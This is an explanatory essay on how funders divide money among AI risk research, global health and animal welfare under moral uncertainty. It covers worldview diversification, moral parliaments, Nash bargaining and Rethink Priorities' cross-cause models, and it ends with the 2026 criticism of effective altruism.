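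The case for pandemic prevention and asteroid detection depends on future people even more than the case for AI research does. In the table, neither beats bednets even with 100 trillion future lives, but both do with a quintillion, Greaves and MacAskill's middle estimate. Someone who expects 100 trillion future lives, because they think humanity will stay on Earth for a million years, could therefore rank AI first and still prefer bednets to the other two.

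Governments often pay around $10 million to prevent a death. AI risk research costs less than that per death prevented in every row, even with the most pessimistic guess and only living people counted. Jones's model can also justify large spending without counting future people if the risk is high enough. Concern for people alive today could therefore be enough to favour AI risk research over many ordinary safety programmes, though not necessarily over the best global health charities.

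## Dividing money among causes when moral views differ

Whether AI risk research looks better than bednets depends largely on how much future people count, and including farm animals makes the ranking even less certain. A donor who is sure about these moral questions can give everything to the cause they rank highest. Most large funders are unsure, so some have looked for ways to divide a budget among several moral views.

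### Why a single ranking is hard to defend

Even comparing two charities that save lives requires a moral judgement. According to Olson, Dario Amodei wrote in 2010 that an adult's death is "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". If it is 2.5 times worse, saving an adult for $10,000 does as much good per dollar as saving an infant for $4,000. If the two deaths are equally bad, the same money does 2.5 times as much good saving infants.

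The differences are far larger when the causes include helping animals. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) estimates that a bednet charity can provide an extra year of human life for about $100. Campaigns against cages on egg farms could spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen then has two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. Someone who values hens and humans equally should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets. Someone who values a human 100 times as much as a hen should still think they do 100 times as much good, and someone who gives hens no weight should think the campaigns do no good.

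Averaging over these views gives different answers depending on the unit. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that a human matters as much as 100 chickens or as much as a million. If the donor measures value in humans, a chicken is worth about 0.005 humans on average, so one human equals 200 chickens. If the donor measures value in chickens, a human is worth about 500,000 chickens on average. Open Philanthropy described this problem in 2018 and found no clear principle for choosing the unit. It imagined that $500 could improve either one year of human life or 500,000 years of chicken life. Spending the money on chickens would do 2,500 times as much good with humans as the unit, but about the same amount of good with chickens as the unit.

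Donors also differ in how much risk they accept and how far they trust speculative estimates. One donor may accept a project that will probably fail if its average benefit is high, while another wants to be fairly sure of helping someone. Rethink Priorities found that much of the expected value in its 2023 model, even for fairly simple projects, came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs. A donor who distrusts those combinations could reverse a ranking without changing any moral view.

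### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy's answer was worldview diversification, which means giving substantial money according to each worldview a funder finds highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs, about both facts and values, that favours a certain kind of giving.

Karnofsky's first argument relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that once a cause such as AI risk was getting tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. If a budget is split equally among ten worldviews, the favourite cause of one might do 5 units of good and those of the other nine 1 unit each, for a total of 14. Putting the whole budget into the best cause would only double its 5 units to 10.

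With these returns, concentrating the money does more good than dividing it once the best cause is more than nine times as good as each of the others. This limits the argument for dividing money between AI risk and other causes, because Greaves and MacAskill's inputs make AI risk work thousands of times as good as bednets if future people count. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when causes differ that much, but he thought the plausible worldviews were closer together than such calculations suggest, partly because some thoughtful people who know the arguments for each worldview still reject it.

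His other main argument doesn't require comparing values on one scale. Suppose people with different values met before knowing which of them would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would pay for the others' best causes too, up to the point where returns fall sharply. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who agree to share any lottery winnings. But nobody made such an agreement, and the argument doesn't determine how large each share should be.

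Diversifying also has practical benefits. A funder with staff in several fields can change direction if its views change, and can advise donors who have different values. It can also learn more about its own judgement, because if ten long shots in different fields all fail, that suggests something is wrong with how it chooses. Karnofsky did not think any of this justified diversification for someone who gives $100, or even $100,000, a year.

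In 2018 Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into budgets for the long-term future, for people in the near term, and for people and animals in the near term. It expected to give at least half to the long-term budget and about 10% to straightforward charity, such as GiveWell's recommendations. Each budget would have its own standard for judging grants.

A donor could also make trades between the budgets. Suppose cage-free campaigns do the equivalent of improving 5 years of human life per dollar, while ordinary global health charities improve 0.002. The donor then finds a medical project that would improve 2 years per dollar, but only for the first $1 million. A donor who ranked every option on a single scale would reject the project and fund more cage-free campaigns. Open Philanthropy thought money should move from the animal budget to the project, because the donor would give up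 an ordinary opportunity to help animals for an opportunity to help humans that was a thousand times better than usual.

### Moral parliaments

A moral parliament is a more formal way of sharing a budget. The donor imagines an assembly of delegates for different worldviews, and each worldview gets seats in proportion to the donor's confidence in it. Rethink Priorities built an online version in which each worldview has settings for how much animals, future people, happiness, justice and risk-taking matter. The software uses these settings to score 19 hypothetical projects, and the user chooses a rule for turning the scores into grants.

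Rethink Priorities also filled a parliament with worldviews common among effective altruists, based partly on a 2019 survey in which about two thirds identified as utilitarians. The delegates chose among nine projects, three each for global health, animals and global catastrophic risks. The results varied greatly depending on the rules the parliament used.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
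| Favourite theory | Follow the worldview with the most confidence | Strongly favours catastrophic risks |
| Highest expected value | Average the scores, weighted by confidence | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Delegates rank the options | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Fund what many delegates find acceptable | A broad mix, with little standard global health |
| Nash bargaining | Delegates negotiate over shares of the budget | One of the two widest mixes |

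An example shows why the rules divide money differently. A donor has equal confidence in three moral outlooks, and a delegate for each outlook helps decide how to divide $100 million. The invented scores below show how much good each delegate thinks $1 million would do in each cause, regardless of how much the cause has already received.

| Outlook | AI risk research | Global health | Farm animals |
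|---|---|---|---|
| Future people count fully | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Only people alive today count | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Animals count heavily | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The average score is about 3,335 for AI, 333 for animals and 3 for global health, so giving everything to AI has the highest expected value. This would hold even if the donor had only 5% confidence in the future-people outlook and divided the rest equally between the other two. Under equal shares, each delegate spends a third of the money on its favourite cause.

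Nash bargaining picks the division that maximizes the product of the delegates' total scores. If *a*, *h* and *f* are the millions given to AI, health and farm animals, the product is 10,000*a* × (4*a* + 10*h*) × 1,000*f*. The product is zero if any delegate's total score is zero.

| Method | AI risk research | Global health | Farm animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
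| Equal shares | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |
| Nash bargaining | $55.6 million | $11.1 million | $33.3 million |

AI gets the most under bargaining because two delegates value it. The bargain doesn't depend on the size of the 10,000. If it were 10, the split would be the same, but maximizing expected value would put the whole budget into animals. Bargaining therefore prevents one outlook from determining the whole budget just by assigning enormous stakes to a cause.

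The result depends on what happens if the talks fail. The product above is based on nobody getting anything in that case. If each delegate would instead get a third of the money, the delegate for people alive today would reject the bargain, because it lowers that outlook's total score from 467 to 333. No division would make one delegate better off than equal shares would without making another worse off.

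Assumptions about the projects matter too. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the assumed scale of a fictional campaign for AI and other safety laws by ten, the campaign went from a poor result to a strong one under expected value and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting.

### What Rethink Priorities' models find

In 2023, Rethink Priorities compared existential risk projects with work on health and animals, counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. It did not study AI separately. The table shows some of its estimates for a donor who cares only about average results.

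| Project | Years of healthy life per $1,000, in human terms |
|---|---|
| Existential risk, if $1 billion lowers it by 2 in 100,000 | 13 |
| Bednets | 19 |
| Existential risk, if $1 billion lowers it by 16 in 100,000 | 188 |
| Existential risk, if $1 billion lowers it by 72 in 100,000 | 844 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight for hens | 73 |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' weight for hens | 1,132 |

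So even without counting the far future, existential risk work can be ten times as good as bednets, but only if $1 billion lowers the risk by about 15 in 100,000. Greaves and MacAskill assume a far smaller reduction for AI. With Rethink Priorities' own weights for hens, cage-free campaigns beat every existential risk project in its study except those it considered implausibly effective.

Risk aversion also changes how causes rank. Suppose a project will either lower the risk of catastrophe or, with a 45% chance, raise it by half as much. On average, it does 0.55 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.325 times as much good as a sure success. A donor who weights harm two and a half times as heavily as benefit gets −0.0125 instead, and so would prefer to do nothing. If the chance of harm is 10%, the same donor gets 0.775.

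Rethink Priorities' results follow this pattern. Projects with a 45% chance of backfiring, given that they had any effect, were worse than nothing for a donor even slightly averse to making no difference or doing harm. Projects with a 10% chance of backfiring were still better than nothing under small to moderate aversion, though most of the plausible ones were no longer ten times as good as bednets. They did better for donors who valued lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened.

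Some kinds of caution can favour riskier charities. *Causes and uncertainty*, Rethink Priorities' overview of this research, reports that one kind of risk aversion strengthens the case for helping insects, which may not have feelings, while two other kinds weaken it.

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) began using a newer model to divide real donations through its Cross-Cause Fund. The model works in four steps:

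1. Staff estimate how much good each of a set of existing grantmaking funds does, when the benefits arrive, and how quickly returns fall. One of these funds is Longview Philanthropy's fund for AI safety.
2. They define 14 worldviews, with different weights for animals and future people and different attitudes to risk, and assign a level of confidence to each.
3. The software scores every fund under every worldview, then hands out an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives money.
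4. It repeats this with several rules for combining worldviews and averages the results.

AI's score depends heavily on which worldviews are chosen. If a worldview gives any substantial weight to benefits more than 500 years away, preventing catastrophes gets an enormous score unless the worldview is also risk-averse. Some of the 14 therefore give the far future no weight, which leaves room for other causes. Worldviews that include a chance of an AI catastrophe soon also lower the scores of everything else. For instance, a 10% chance lowers a bednet fund's score by 10%.

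Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges several weaknesses in its model. Small changes in how much extinction risk the staff attribute to AI, rather than to pandemics or nuclear war, can move large parts of the budget. Some worldviews include a rule for distrusting extreme estimates, which starts at the top 2.5% of results, and a different cut-off would change the recommendation. The model also turns duty-based moral theories into scores, although people who hold those theories do not reason that way.

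Two readers raised objections that apply to any such exercise. Nick Laing thought the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk, which could affect the hundreds of judgement calls in the model. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased, and that publishing the assumptions lets critics show which ones are wrong. Vasco Grilo did this for the weight given to shrimp. The lowest weight above zero in the fund's public quiz makes a shrimp worth 0.1% of a human, about a thousand times more than a weight based on the number of neurons. Davis answered that users can enter their own weights in the advanced version.

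So far the fund has had little influence on where money goes. It distributed just over $700,000 in its first round, according to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*.

### How funders divide their money in practice

Coefficient Giving's grants fit the broad outline of its 2018 plan. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) counts about $840 million in Coefficient Giving grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million, or 58%, went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI, and about $150 million, or 18%, went to global health and development. The emphasis on catastrophic risks had grown, and Open Philanthropy credited Karnofsky with leading that change. AI should account for about half of the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to give away in 2026.

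What determines the exact shares is much less clear. The 2018 plan proposed that staff write down their own estimates of key moral and factual questions, discuss their differences and find the median. This was only meant to inform Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who would make the final decision. A reader of Open Philanthropy's annual review (2024) complained that it did not explain the split between spending on animals and on people. Without published weights for each worldview, outsiders cannot tell how much of the split comes from the method and how much from the donors' preferences.

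In 2016, Karnofsky thought tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a field like AI risk, with diminishing returns beyond that. Coefficient Giving now plans to spend more than ten times that amount, so it must either see many more good projects than he did or accept lower returns.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the judgements of several people instead of several moral theories. In its S-process, each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, showing how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. Software then spends each evaluator's share of the budget a little at a time, always on the applicant whose next dollar that evaluator values most. Suppose two evaluators have $1 million each, and they agree that the first $600,000 for a laboratory is the best use of money and that any more would be wasted. Each pays $300,000 and has $700,000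 left for projects on which they disagree.

Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a version for more donors, who can see the evaluations before committing any money. If two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each gives in that round, so someone giving $30 million pays three times as much as someone giving $10 million. This reduces the incentive to wait for others to pay. But each donor still decides which evaluators to trust, and evaluators who share a moral outlook will not represent people who reject it.

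Persuasion has so far influenced donors from AI companies more than models for dividing money have. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that people tied to the industry gave about $40 million to farm animal welfare in the first seven months of 2026, an estimate from Lewis Bollard, who runs Coefficient Giving's work in that field. Much of the interest followed Bollard's August 2025 appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel then offered to match $250,000 in donations, and donors used up the offer in less than two days. These gifts are weak evidence of how Anthropic employees will eventually divide their money, since most of them cannot yet sell or give away the bulk of their shares.

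### Who gets to decide

All these methods let the donor decide which worldviews are plausible enough to include. Worldview diversification makes rich donors pay for values other than their favourites, but only for values they have chosen to include. The delegates in a moral parliament exist only in the donor's model, and the people who receive aid, such as bednets, have no vote.

Jacobin argues that effective altruists' money increasingly pays for conferences, fellowships and research jobs for other effective altruists. Funders and grantees do have ties to each other. Rethink Priorities, for instance, has received grants from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and two of the animal funds in its own model, although it discloses this and says those organisations have no part in its recommendations. But research grants always pay researchers, and many people in a small speciality know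 each other. To show that funders favour insiders, one would have to compare successful applicants with equally good outsiders whom the funders rejected.

Jacobin's further claim that AI safety is no longer neglected is weaker, because it relies on Anthropic's stock market value. That value reflects what investors think Anthropic's AI business is worth, and is a poor measure of spending on AI risk research. Jacobin's doubt about tractability is more serious, since nobody has measured how much that research lowers the risk.

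Share ownership creates another conflict, because a donor whose fortune depends on an AI company may hesitate to fund work that would slow the company down, even if the donor worries about AI. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also gives outsiders less control than a foundation would. A private foundation must pay out a minimum share of its assets and file public tax returns, but the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. "Decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary," the Cornell researcher Sarah Wolfolds says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use the fund's shares for lobbying.

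### The political attacks of 2026

By autumn 2026 these moral comparisons had become a political issue in the United States. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated Amodei's 2010 remark about infants and adults as one of the "insane beliefs" behind Anthropic. Other critics object to effective altruism's relationship with wealth. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the movement gave Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding money. Scharpf (2026) writes in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective philanthropy.

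In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) replies that critics judge the movement by a loud minority. She points to GiveWell's estimate that its work has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly young children in poor countries. That record is evidence against the claim that people who make such comparisons neglect infants. Someone who accepts Amodei's ratio would still give to children whenever saving a child costs less than a third as much as saving an adult.

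A funder that refuses to state a ratio still has to choose between causes. A health ministry that spends its last $10,000 on saving one adult, when it could have saved two infants, has valued the adult more than the two infants together. Critics can reasonably dispute the ratio, or object that a few rich people are choosing it for everyone else.

The case for AI risk research also does not depend on these comparisons. In their cost-benefit analysis, Shulman and Thornley value every American life equally, regardless of age, and leave out animals. Olvera notes that many people with no interest in effective altruism now join AI safety work because they worry about AI.
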